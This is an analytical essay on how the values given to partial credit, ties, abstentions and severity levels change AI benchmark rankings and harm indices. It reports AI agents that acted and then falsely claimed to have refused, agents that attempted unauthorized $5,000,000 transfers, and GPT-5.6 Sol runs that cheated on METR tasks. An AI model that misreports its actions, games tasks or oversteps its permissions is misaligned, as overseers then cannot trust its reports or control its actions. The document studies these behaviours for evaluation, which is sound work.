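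For graded tasks, working time may be the natural unit. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, a done task needs no further work, and a failed one takes no time to discard. If a partly done task takes 45 minutes to finish, it saves 15 of the 60 minutes, so the middle category's value is 0.25 and A is ahead of B. If it takes 30 minutes, the value is 0.5 and B is ahead. Recording the time can also show that the categories are in the wrong order. A partly done task that takes 70 minutes to fix is worse than a failed one, and no admissible scoring can represent that.

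Amounts of money and numbers of people affected can also be averaged and compared as ratios, but the results don't show how much those quantities are worth. Moffat observes that a pay rise of $50 a week may be worth as much to a junior professor as a rise of $100 is to someone one rank higher. A university can add up dollars to find its wage bill, but it would still have to ask its staff how much they gain from promotion.

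## How much do AI capability scores depend on partial successes, ties and abstentions?

People who run AI evaluations often take the value of a partly done task from their software and seldom ask users what it is worth. By default, Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, scores "correct" as 1, "partial" as 0.5, and both "incorrect" and "no answer" as 0. These values put system B from the earlier examples ahead of system A, and they treat an admission of ignorance the same as a wrong answer.

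### Ties with human experts

In a head-to-head comparison, a tie is the middle category. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations, built from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Graders compared a model's work with an expert's and could call a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models' work at the time was approaching the experts' in quality. How close a model appears to be depends partly on the value given to a tie.

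Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons with experts, ties 15% and loses 45%. It scores 40% if a tie counts as zero, 47.5% if a tie counts as half a win, and 55% if a tie counts as a whole win. Under the last rule the experts score 60%, so the model's 55% doesn't mean it beat them. The two scores add up to more than 100% because each tie counts as a win for both sides. A model that wins as often as it loses then scores (1 + share tied)/2, which is 57.5% with 15% ties, instead of 50%.

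As in the rank tests, the value of a tie can't change which side is ahead in a head-to-head comparison, but it can change how two models rank when graders compare each one with the experts. If a second model wins 36% and ties 25%, the first model leads when a tie is worth less than 0.4 of a win, and the second leads when it is worth more. Reporting wins, ties and losses separately lets readers check whether the ranking depends on the value of a tie.

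### The value of "I don't know"

On a test of factual questions, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or decline to answer. If declining is better than being wrong and worse than being right, these outcomes form a three-category scale whose middle value has to be chosen. Leaderboards that report accuracy, the share of right answers, set that value to 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so a model never loses by guessing. Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that on a question with four options, a blind guess scores 0.25 on average and an abstention scores 0.

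Other scoring rules deduct points for wrong answers. In one such rule, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the evaluator chooses. Kalai and colleagues (2026) proposed stating the rule in the prompt in a different form, with a score of *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives the conversion between the two forms:

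| Outcome | Score with a penalty | The same score, multiplied by 1 − *t*, plus *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | *t* |
| Wrong | −*t*/(1 − *t*) | 0 |

So *t* is the middle value. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes an abstention worth 0.5, a penalty of 3 makes it worth 0.75, and a penalty of 9 makes it worth 0.9.

The score for abstaining, *t*, also determines when a model should answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* if it answers and *t* if it abstains, so it should answer only if *p* is greater than *t*. An analyst can use the same kind of gamble to find the middle value a user gives to partial work.

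A model's mean score is its share of right answers plus *t* times its share of abstentions. Ravikumar lists these shares for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The models date from 2024 and have long been superseded, so the figures only illustrate the method.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47% |
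| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |

o1-preview dominates GPT-4o, because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones. No value of *t* can reverse their order. o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do have a break-even value:

*t* = (0.427 − 0.289) / (0.350 − 0.092) = 0.53

o1-preview leads below 0.53 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads above it. But a program that says "I don't know" to every question scores *t*, and a model beats that program only if its accuracy when it answers is greater than *t*. At 0.53, neither model does. The order of the two models therefore reverses only for users who would do better without either of them on questions like these.

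The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matters more in practice. The two models score equally when *t* is 0.27, and both score higher than a model that always abstains until *t* reaches 0.39. GPT-4o is the better choice for a user who values an abstention at 0.2, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the better choice for one who values it at 0.35.

### Publishing the score at every threshold

Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards publish scores for the whole range of *t*, because creative writing, medical advice and legal advice put very different prices on an error. One number is enough to cover every possible rule. Whatever points an evaluator gives for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, the rule has the same effect on the ranking as:

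*t* = (points for abstaining − points for a wrong answer) / (points for a right answer − points for a wrong answer)

A fixed penalty gives only one point on this curve. Ravikumar cites AA-Omniscience, a 2025 benchmark with a penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. A program that never answers would score exactly zero, so the other 33 models did no better than that program at *t* = 0.5, though some might do better at a lower threshold.

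At high thresholds, a program that never answers may come top of the leaderboard. Ravikumar accepts that this ranking would be correct for a user with that threshold but useless as a measure of capability, and so proposes that leaderboards also report each model's abstention rate and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. The proposal covers only questions with a definite answer. In a long report, a model may be sure of some statements and unsure of others, so a single label of "answered" or "abstained" doesn't fit.

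Someone also has to decide which replies are abstentions. A model may write three sentences about a topic without answering the question. In Moon's tests of open-weight models, 12.7% of replies declined in the first sentence, and an LLM grader judged that another 7.7% declined only in substance. For one model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while only 1% counted under a rule that required an explicit refusal. A difference that large could change a break-even value considerably before anyone chooses *t*.

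### Why rescoring old answers isn't enough

Ravikumar's method applies each threshold to answers that a model has already given. This is fair to a model that would have answered the same way under any rule, but a good test-taker guesses more when the penalty for a wrong answer is smaller.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the other half, and can distinguish the two halves. If the test rewards only correct answers, the model answers everything and scores 0.65. If the test is then rescored with each abstention worth *t* = 0.75, the model still scores 0.65, less than the 0.75 it would get by abstaining on every question. If it had been given this rule before the test, it would have answered only the first half and scored 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.83. A cautious user who relied on the rescored result would wrongly avoid this model.

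Running the test again with the rule in the prompt seems to solve the problem, but only if models follow the rule. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using questions from two sets of factual trivia. The mean abstention rate at *t* = 0.75 depended heavily on the wording of the instructions:

| Instructions at *t* = 0.75 | Mean abstention rate |
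|---|---|
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues wrote it | 20% |
| The same rule, plus a line restricting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |
| The rule as a deduction of points | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule, plus a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |

The threshold itself had almost no effect. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without that line, the rate fell by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should make a model abstain more often. With the line, the rate was already 93% at *t* = 0.5 and had little room to rise, but that can't explain why it fell without the line.

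Moon also checked the decisions on individual questions. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold has changed its estimate of being right. On average, models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and one model broke it on 40%. Even when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, the threshold had little effect on their decisions. They averaged 0.04 on a measure that is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores it.

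Larger models may adjust better to the threshold *t*. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues found four frontier models that abstained more as *t* rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored lower than if they had abstained on every question. For such models, rescoring old answers at a new threshold misses the change in behaviour. For Moon's small models, rescoring would give nearly the same result as a new run, but changing the wording could change the result considerably.

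Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, found a similar contrast with commercial models. They removed the right option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that abstaining was always best, and looked at questions that a model had originally answered correctly and reliably. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time with stated penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. GPT-5-mini's rate was 23.5% when the prompt only described the scoring, and 12.8% when it also warned that there might be no valid option. The warning reduced Gemini 3 Flash's rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

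The flat response to the penalty is weaker evidence than it looks. A right answer scored 4 points, so under the three penalties a model should answer when its confidence exceeds only 0.11, 0.20 and 0.33. A model that was fairly confident in a wrong option should therefore choose it under all three rules, and a model that realised no option was valid should always abstain. The effect of the warning is harder to dismiss, because the questions and the scoring stayed the same.

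Evaluators can make a model answer every question, record its confidence, and apply the threshold themselves, so they don't have to rely on the model to follow an instruction to abstain. Moon tried this with a confidence measure calibrated on questions whose answers were known. At *t* = 0.5, this method scored 0.067 higher than the "I abstain" prompt, and at 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. But when Moon calibrated the measure on one set of trivia and applied it to the other, the method scored 0.071 lower than the prompt at 0.75. It therefore needs labelled questions similar to those users will ask.

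### Silent inaction by agents

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out tasks, so declining a task means both not taking the action and telling the user. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or query the other. For instance, in the task it should refuse or query, two records might disagree about which version of a document has been approved. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly.

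On the versions that called for restraint, the 17 models behaved in four ways:

- They refused or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs.
- They withheld the action but didn't tell the user in 17.8%.
- They went ahead in 19.7%.
- They acted and then claimed to have refused in 2.6%.

The headline score gives silent inaction the value 0. Liu and colleagues rescored every model with values of 0.5 and 1. The following table shows the percentage of pairs each model passed, for six of the models.

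| Model | Silence worth 0 | Silence worth 0.5 | Silence worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4 | 67.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 61.6 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6 | 59.0 | 65.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.5 | 45.5 | 57.6 |

The rank correlation with the headline order is 0.958 with half credit and 0.809 with full credit, where 1 means the order is unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first at every credit value. Claude Opus 4.7 falls from second to fifth with full credit because it seldom stops without saying so.

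Each score changes linearly with the value given to silence, so the break-even values can be calculated from the table. GPT-5.5 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6 when silence is worth more than 0.14, and Claude Opus 4.7 only when it is worth more than 0.82. Because of sampling error, the 95% interval for each headline score extends about 5.5 points either way, so the order of models one or two points apart is uncertain whatever value silence is given.

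Liu and colleagues gave a silent stall a value of 0 because it leaves the user nothing to act on. That is a good reason when someone is waiting for a result, such as a traveller who believes the agent has booked a flight. But it gives a silent stall the same value as taking the wrong action. In the simulated tests, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 that they should not have transferred, and failed only because the account had too little money. Someone mainly worried about irreversible mistakes could reasonably give a silent stall a value close to 1. The value probably ought to differ between tasks, which a single number for the whole benchmark doesn't allow.

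The benchmark has a second middle category, a pair in which the agent handles only one version correctly. Liu and colleagues give this no credit either, and the reason is stronger here. An agent that simply carries out every task gets one version of each pair right, so it would score 50% if such pairs earned half credit. It scores 0 when it must get both versions right.

Other choices can matter as much as partial credit. Liu and colleagues reran Kimi K2.5 in a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Its score rose from 33.5% to 45.4%, almost exactly as much as half credit for silence would have raised it. They had also left out 83 runs that ended without a usable response, mostly because the agent ran out of turns. If those runs count as failures, Claude Opus 4.7 moves ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 58.2% to 57.4%. This changes which model ranks first, although the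 two are statistically tied either way.

### Runs in which the model cheats

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counts runs in which the model cheated.

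A benchmark percentage can't vary by that much, because it has to stay between 0 and 100. A time horizon is the task length at which a model's estimated chance of success is 50%, and it can be longer than any task in the test. Suppose that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 0.6. If counting the results differently raises the success rate at some length from 60% to 80%, the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, and the horizon becomes nearly four times as long. METR had warned in May that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures are weak evidence of the model's true horizon.

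When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it could have completed the task honestly, so cheating isn't a middle category in the way that partial work is. Counting such runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have and gives the lowest estimate, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have and gives the highest. Dropping them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted honestly, which overstates the model's capability if it cheats mostly on tasks that it finds too hard. An evaluator can investigate which assumption is right by removing the opportunity to cheat and running the same tasks again.

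For people who want to know whether they can trust the model, a run with cheating may be worse than an honest failure. Counting it as a failure, a success or a missing run can't show that, so they need the share of runs with cheating as a separate figure.

### Partial progress in a laboratory trial

The same issue affects studies of uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a randomised trial whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused to make a virus. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Much stronger models have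 appeared since, so the trial provides little evidence about the uplift available now, but it clearly shows how the choice of outcome measure affects the result.

The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed it, against 6.6% of the group without. But the language-model group was ahead in four of the five separate tasks. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the language-model group was ahead at 21 of them. It was behind only at the final step of assembling DNA, so neither group dominates the other even within that task.

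Because nobody could complete the sequence without first growing cells, the published results form a three-category scale:

| Cut-off | With language models | Internet only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the cell task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +14 points |
| Completed the whole sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | −1 point |

If completing only the cell task is worth more than 9% of completing the whole sequence, the group with language models has the higher mean. Below 9%, the group without them does.

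There are arguments for both values. If the fear is that a novice will produce a dangerous virus alone within a few weeks, someone who ends up with healthy cells but no virus should get almost no credit. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. More time, a skilled partner or a better model could help them do so. A follow-up study could test this by giving the same people several more weeks. Partial progress could then be valued by an estimate of how often it leads to success, rather than by argument.

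Chance could account for either difference. Two more completions in the group with language models would have put it ahead on the whole sequence too. Hong and colleagues had chosen the number of participants by assuming completion rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. The difference on the cell task was also just short of significance (*p* = 0.059), although it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

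Using a statistical model fitted after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made completion of the sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is higher than the 0.79 given by the raw completion rates because the model uses people's success on individual tasks to estimate their chance of completing all three. For each of four tasks, they also estimated how much language models raised the odds of reaching a more advanced step, and the probability that the effect was positive ranged from 81% to 96%. But this analysis gives only one odds ratio per task, so it can't show that the language-model group was ahead at the early steps of assembling DNA and behind at the last.

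The cut-offs involved some judgement. After the study ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because the original was unrealistic with the materials they had provided. They did this before learning which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new cut-off to favour either result.

### Capability levels in safety frameworks

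Developers of advanced AI systems publish safety frameworks that sort dangerous capabilities into levels, such as "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's framework, and attach safeguards to each. A rule that requires certain safeguards for every model at "High" or above depends only on the order of the levels, because nobody adds or averages them. The rule works the same way whether "Critical" is twice or a hundred times as serious as "High".

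The distances can still matter earlier in the process, when a developer decides which level a model has reached. Suppose a panel grades a model's plan on 20 requirements, and the model needs 12 points to reach the higher level. If the plan meets 10 requirements, partly meets 6 and misses 4, it scores 10 + 6*m*, where *m* is the value of a partly met requirement. The model then reaches the higher level only if *m* is at least 1/3, so it qualifies with the usual half point but not under strict pass/fail grading. Weighting the requirements unequally would add more choices like this.

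An uplift ratio, which divides the average result with AI by the average result without it, also depends on the middle value. In the laboratory trial, the ratio changes as follows with the value of completing only the cell task:

| Value of completing only the cell task | Mean with language models | Mean with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.13 |
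| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The choice of middle values would change a framework's answer if its threshold were any ratio above 1, but not if it were a doubling, because the estimated ratio never exceeds 1.25. Sampling error makes even the conclusion about doubling uncertain, since the 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Ratios are especially unstable when few people succeed without AI, because one extra success in that group can change the result substantially.

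A developer can avoid assigning a value to partial success by defining the capability level with a single cut-off, such as at least one novice in ten completing the whole sequence with a model's help. Developers and outside reviewers would then agree on whether a given set of results meets the definition. But this rule would treat a model that gets most novices to the last step the same as one that gives them no help, even if a small improvement in the next version would be enough for them to finish.

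## Do severity ratings of AI harms survive a change of values?

A safety framework can attach rules to ordered levels without adding the levels up. People who record harm caused by AI often do add them up, to find out which kinds of harm are worst on average. To do this they need a value for each level of severity, and equally spaced values are an especially poor guess here.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, defines five severity levels. The last two columns show two possible sets of codes.

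| Level | Harm | Codes 1 to 5 | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 1 | 1 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or material effects on finances, property or civil liberties | 3 | 100 |
| Severe | A few people killed or gravely injured, or significant regional disruption | 4 | 1,000 |
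| Critical | Many people killed | 5 | 10,000 |

With severity coded from 1 to 5, two critical incidents count as much as ten negligible ones, and the step from a few deaths to many is no larger than the step from an easily remedied expense to limited damage.

A tenfold step between levels is easier to defend for harms that people can count, such as deaths or money lost. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates incidents from the database on a similar scale, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and separately shows how many people each incident affected. The thresholds for people affected are 1,000 and 1 million, a thousandfold difference.

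The levels above "minor inconvenience" also include harm that nearly happened. An incident that almost killed someone can have the same level as one that did, and no choice of codes can capture such large differences within a level.

Suppose two AI systems, G and H, each have 100 recorded incidents:

| Level | G | H |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 90 | 30 |
| Minor | 5 | 40 |
| Moderate | 2 | 30 |
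| Severe | 2 | 0 |
| Critical | 1 | 0 |

H has the worse average with the codes 1 to 5 (2.00 against 1.19), but G does with powers of ten (123.4 against 34.3). Neither dominates, because H has more incidents at or above "minor" and "moderate", while G has more at or above "severe" and "critical".

If each level is *r* times as serious as the one below, the order changes when *r* is about 4.8. An analyst therefore only has to show that the right factor is clearly more or less than five, not that it is exactly ten.

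If the severity levels are scored in powers of ten and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three middle levels fall at about 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. This scoring has a non-linearity cost of 0.87. That is far above the range Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible for life satisfaction, but their range is no guide to the value of deaths.

A practical disadvantage of steep codes is that a few incidents can determine the average. If a rater had classed G's one critical incident as severe, G's average would be 33.4 instead of 123.4, and H would have the worse record under both sets of codes.

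### An index that averages ranks

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a way to rank harms that they say needs only the order of severity levels. Their index, AIH, is based on the area under a curve. To draw the curve for *M* levels, the analyst plots the points (*F*<sub>*k*</sub>, *k*/*M*), where *F*<sub>*k*</sub> is the share of cases at level *k* or lower, and joins them with straight lines, starting from (0, 0).

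The area consists of one strip for each level. The strip for level *k* is as wide as that level's share of cases, *f*<sub>*k*</sub>, and its height rises from (*k* − 1)/*M* to *k*/*M*, so its average height is (*k* − 1/2)/*M*. Adding the strips gives:

AIH = *f*<sub>1</sub>(1 − 1/2)/*M* + … + *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*M* − 1/2)/*M* = (mean rank − 1/2)/*M*

AIH is therefore a mean that assigns equally spaced values to the levels. On a six-level scale, these values are 1/12, 3/12, 5/12, 7/12, 9/12 and 11/12.

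Vei and colleagues point out that changing a severity label from 9 to 10 leaves the index unchanged, but this is only because the formula replaces the labels with evenly spaced ranks. An analyst who converted every set of codes to 1, 2, 3 and so on before averaging would get an average that is just as stable.

Adding an unused level to a severity scale can change which harm has the higher AIH, because AIH depends on the spacing between levels as well as their order. If the scale's designers insert an unused level between the top two, the incidents stay in the same order, but the distance between the old top two levels becomes twice as large as the distance between any other neighboring levels that were already on the scale.

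As support for their index, Vei and colleagues compare it with the Criticality Index from research on cyber risk, and find that the two agree closely. They also show that one is a linear function of the other, so the agreement is guaranteed and can't count as independent evidence. The Criticality Index is the average of the cut-off shares above the lowest level, which is the usual equal-spacing mean with the ends at 0 and 1. (The printed formula adds the shares at or below each level, which would make the index fall as harm gets worse. The published values fit a sum from the top.)

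AIH measures average severity, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure inequality. Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is, like the Gini coefficient for income. But if every incident were at the highest level, AIH would be at its maximum, while the Gini coefficient would be 0 because all the incidents would be equally severe.

### Changing the order and changing the spacing

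Vei and colleagues applied the index to 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They ranked nine groups of people who might be harmed, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and used each group's rank as the severity of harm to that group. They present this order as an illustration that users can replace. Under this order, the death of a worker would rank below an inconvenience to the general public.

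Political and economic harms had the highest AIH, 0.85, and financial and business harms the lowest, 0.51. These figures correspond to average ranks of 8.15 and 5.09 out of 9.

To test whether the ranking of the harms depended on the order of the groups, Vei and colleagues made one, two or five random swaps between neighbouring groups. The ranking barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. They also calculated the lowest and highest AIH that any order of the groups could produce, which were 0.13 and 0.86 for political and economic harms.

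These tests are useful for people who disagree about which group should rank higher. They don't test the spacing between groups, because the formula assigns evenly spaced values to each new order. So they don't help someone who accepts the original order but thinks harm to the general public is ten times as serious as harm to government.

A test of spacing would keep the order of the categories and check whether one harm dominates another across the eight cut-offs. If neither does, the test would measure how unequal the gaps between categories must be to reverse the result. AIH alone isn't enough for this, because two harms can have the same average rank but very different shares of ratings in the top categories.

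### What the MIT ratings can support

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, apply AIH to the MIT data as they stood on 10 June 2026. The data cover 1,498 incidents, each with severity ratings for ten kinds of harm. Each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the incident's description.

The ratings in the data run from 0 to 5, which makes six levels. Giudici and colleagues write that these labels don't justify treating the distances between levels as equal, and they use AIH to avoid doing so. But with six levels, the formula for AIH can be turned round to give the ordinary average of the codes:

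average rating = 6 × AIH − 0.5

The table below gives this average for direct harm. The last column shows another index from the same paper, which measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels.

| Harm | AIH, direct | Average direct rating | Concentration (volume-Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.4985 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.5250 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.5374 |
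| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.5423 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.5538 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.6001 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.6258 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.6428 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.6557 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.6584 |

Physical harm comes seventh because few incidents injure anyone, and equal spacing gives little extra weight to the incidents that do.

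Giudici and colleagues report two of the counts behind the average rating for direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents rated 1 and 10 rated 5. These counts are enough to show how much the average depends on the spacing between ratings. An average of 1.338 over 1,498 incidents means that the ratings add up to 2,004. The incidents rated 1 or 5 contribute 1,216 of this total, so the other 322, rated 0, 2, 3 or 4, contribute 788.

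With equal spacing, the 10 worst incidents account for 2.5% of the total. If a rating of 0 counts as 0, a rating of 1 counts as 1, and each higher rating counts ten times as much as the one below it, the 10 worst incidents account for between 34% and 85% of the total, depending on the ratings of the other 322. The average is then between 78 and 199.

Malicious content has a higher average severity than financial harm when the ratings are equally spaced. When their values are powers of ten, which average is higher depends on how many malicious content incidents have the highest ratings. If none is rated above 3, the average for malicious content is at most 55 and financial harm is worse. If 30 or more are rated 5, malicious content is worse. Both cases are compatible with malicious content's AIH of 0.3588.

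The ranking of financial harm above environmental harm is much more secure. MIT reports that only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1. At least 207 have a direct financial rating above 1, because even if all the unknown ratings were 0 or 4, 197 of them would have to be 4 to make up the missing 788. If MIT's count also holds for the June data, financial harm leads at every cut-off from 2 to 5, so it dominates environmental harm as long as ratings of 0 and 1 both count as no appreciable harm. For most other pairs, the averages can't establish dominance, but a table of the number of incidents at each level would.

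### An index that ignores the order

The main analysis by Giudici and colleagues uses indices of concentration, which avoid the distances between levels by ignoring their order as well. For each kind of harm, they count the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each level then has three counts. One index, the relative distance-Gini, divides each count by the average for its column and measures how far apart the five levels' counts are:

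index = (sum of the distances between all ordered pairs of levels) / (2 × 3 × 5²)

The distance between two levels is the square root of the sum of the three squared differences. The index is high when nearly all the incidents are at the same level in all three columns, whichever level that is. It would be 0.4619 if every incident were negligible in all three columns, and the same if every incident were catastrophic in all three.

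Environmental harm ranks first, at 0.4612, because nearly all its ratings are 1. The other concentration index, in the last column of the table, ranks the ten harms in exactly the reverse order of their direct AIH. Harms rarely rated above negligible come first, and malicious content, which has the highest average severity, comes last.

Giudici and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity, more incidents or more people affected, and they advise readers to consider AIH too. Yet they suggest that the harms with the highest values may deserve closer examination when people set priorities for mitigation. Environmental harm has the highest value because it has almost no serious incidents, which counts against that suggestion.

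### Counting only the highest score

*FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to rate the severity of models' responses to 1,881 English and Chinese requests for help with financial crime or unethical conduct. A score of 1 means a full refusal, and 10 means a complete answer that fully violates legal, ethical or safety guidelines. Only a 10 counts as a violation, so all eight middle scores have the value 0, the same as a full refusal.

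The scoring gives responses rated 8 or 9 the same value as a refusal, which is hard to reconcile with what Hou and colleagues found when they read them. Responses with scores below 6 contained nothing harmful. Those with a 7 usually contained steps that could indirectly support the request, often with disclaimers. Those with an 8 or 9 included illegal steps that could directly enable it, along with warnings or lawful advice.

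Hou and colleagues chose the strict cut-off to be conservative. They argue that including scores of 7 to 9 would raise the violation rates slightly without drastically changing the order of the models. This claim can be checked for one of their test conditions, because they publish its full distribution of scores. The following table compares two small open models on the Chinese requests.

| Score | InternLM3 | Llama 3 |
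|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.0% | 37.6% |
| 9 or higher | 39.3% | 39.2% |
| 8 or higher | 42.2% | 40.9% |
| 7 or higher | 47.6% | 45.5% |
| 6 or higher | 48.6% | 46.3% |
| 5 or higher | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| 4 or higher | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| 3 or higher | 62.0% | 63.6% |
| 2 or higher | 63.8% | 66.9% |
| Mean score | 5.54 | 5.52 |

Llama 3 is less safe if only a score of 10 counts, and InternLM3 is less safe by the mean or by any cut-off from 4 to 9. If scores up to 7 count for nothing and scores of 8 and 9 have the same value, InternLM3 is less safe when that value is more than 0.36 of a full violation. The two models are so close that chance could explain most of these differences. With this many requests, a difference of about three percentage points would be significant if the two sets of responses were independent.

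The cut-off also affects a comparison between languages. In the same condition, 86.1% of Mistral's English responses scored 10, compared with 83.3% of its Chinese ones. But more of its Chinese responses scored 7 or higher (90.9%, compared with 90.3% in English), and their mean score was slightly higher (9.18, compared with 9.15).

Other comparisons don't depend on the cut-off. Hou and colleagues tested six models, including Mistral, GLM-4, InternLM3 and Llama 3. Among these four, Mistral has the highest share of English responses at or above every cut-off, and Llama 3 has the lowest. GLM-4 has a larger share than InternLM3 at cut-offs of 2 and 3, but InternLM3 has the larger share at all the others. If reading the responses shows that those with scores from 1 to 5 contain nothing harmful, an analyst can give these scores the value 0. InternLM3 is then less safe than GLM-4 whatever values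 the scores from 6 to 9 take.

Hou and colleagues checked the judge against three human annotators with training in finance, and the judge and annotators agreed on 93.6% of a sample of responses. This check compared only two outcomes, success and failure, so it supports using the judge to count violations but doesn't show whether a 7 or a 9 deserves partial weight.

### When the printed scale changes the ratings

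So far, the ratings have been fixed and only the analyst's values for them have varied. But a grader shown a different scale might have chosen different categories. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested this in *Change the Number, Change the Answer* by having five LLMs rate texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity.

Each model rated the same texts on 16 scales, which varied in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Jo and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these ways.

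Changing one feature of the scale moved a text's rating by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of the texts from one third of the scale to another, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". The share of texts that moved was 8% to 10% for sentiment, 13% to 15% for political leaning, and 29% to 40% for toxicity.

Rounding explains some of this movement. A three-point scale without decimals allows only 0, 0.5 and 1. If the ratings with decimals were spread evenly, rounding would move them by 0.125 on average, not much less than the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues observed. On a 21-point scale, rounding would move them by only about 0.01, but the observed change was 0.078. Models sample their answers, so some of the remaining movement may be ordinary variation between runs. However, the large effect of negative numbers on toxicity ratings suggests that models also interpret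 the scales differently.

Toxicity ranges from none to a lot and has no opposite. On a scale from −5 to 5, the models seemed to treat 0, the midpoint, as "not toxic". They put many more texts in the top third than on scales without negative numbers. People respond to such labels too. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 survey experiment in which respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when it was numbered from −5 to 5 than from 0 to 10, although the wording at both ends was the same.

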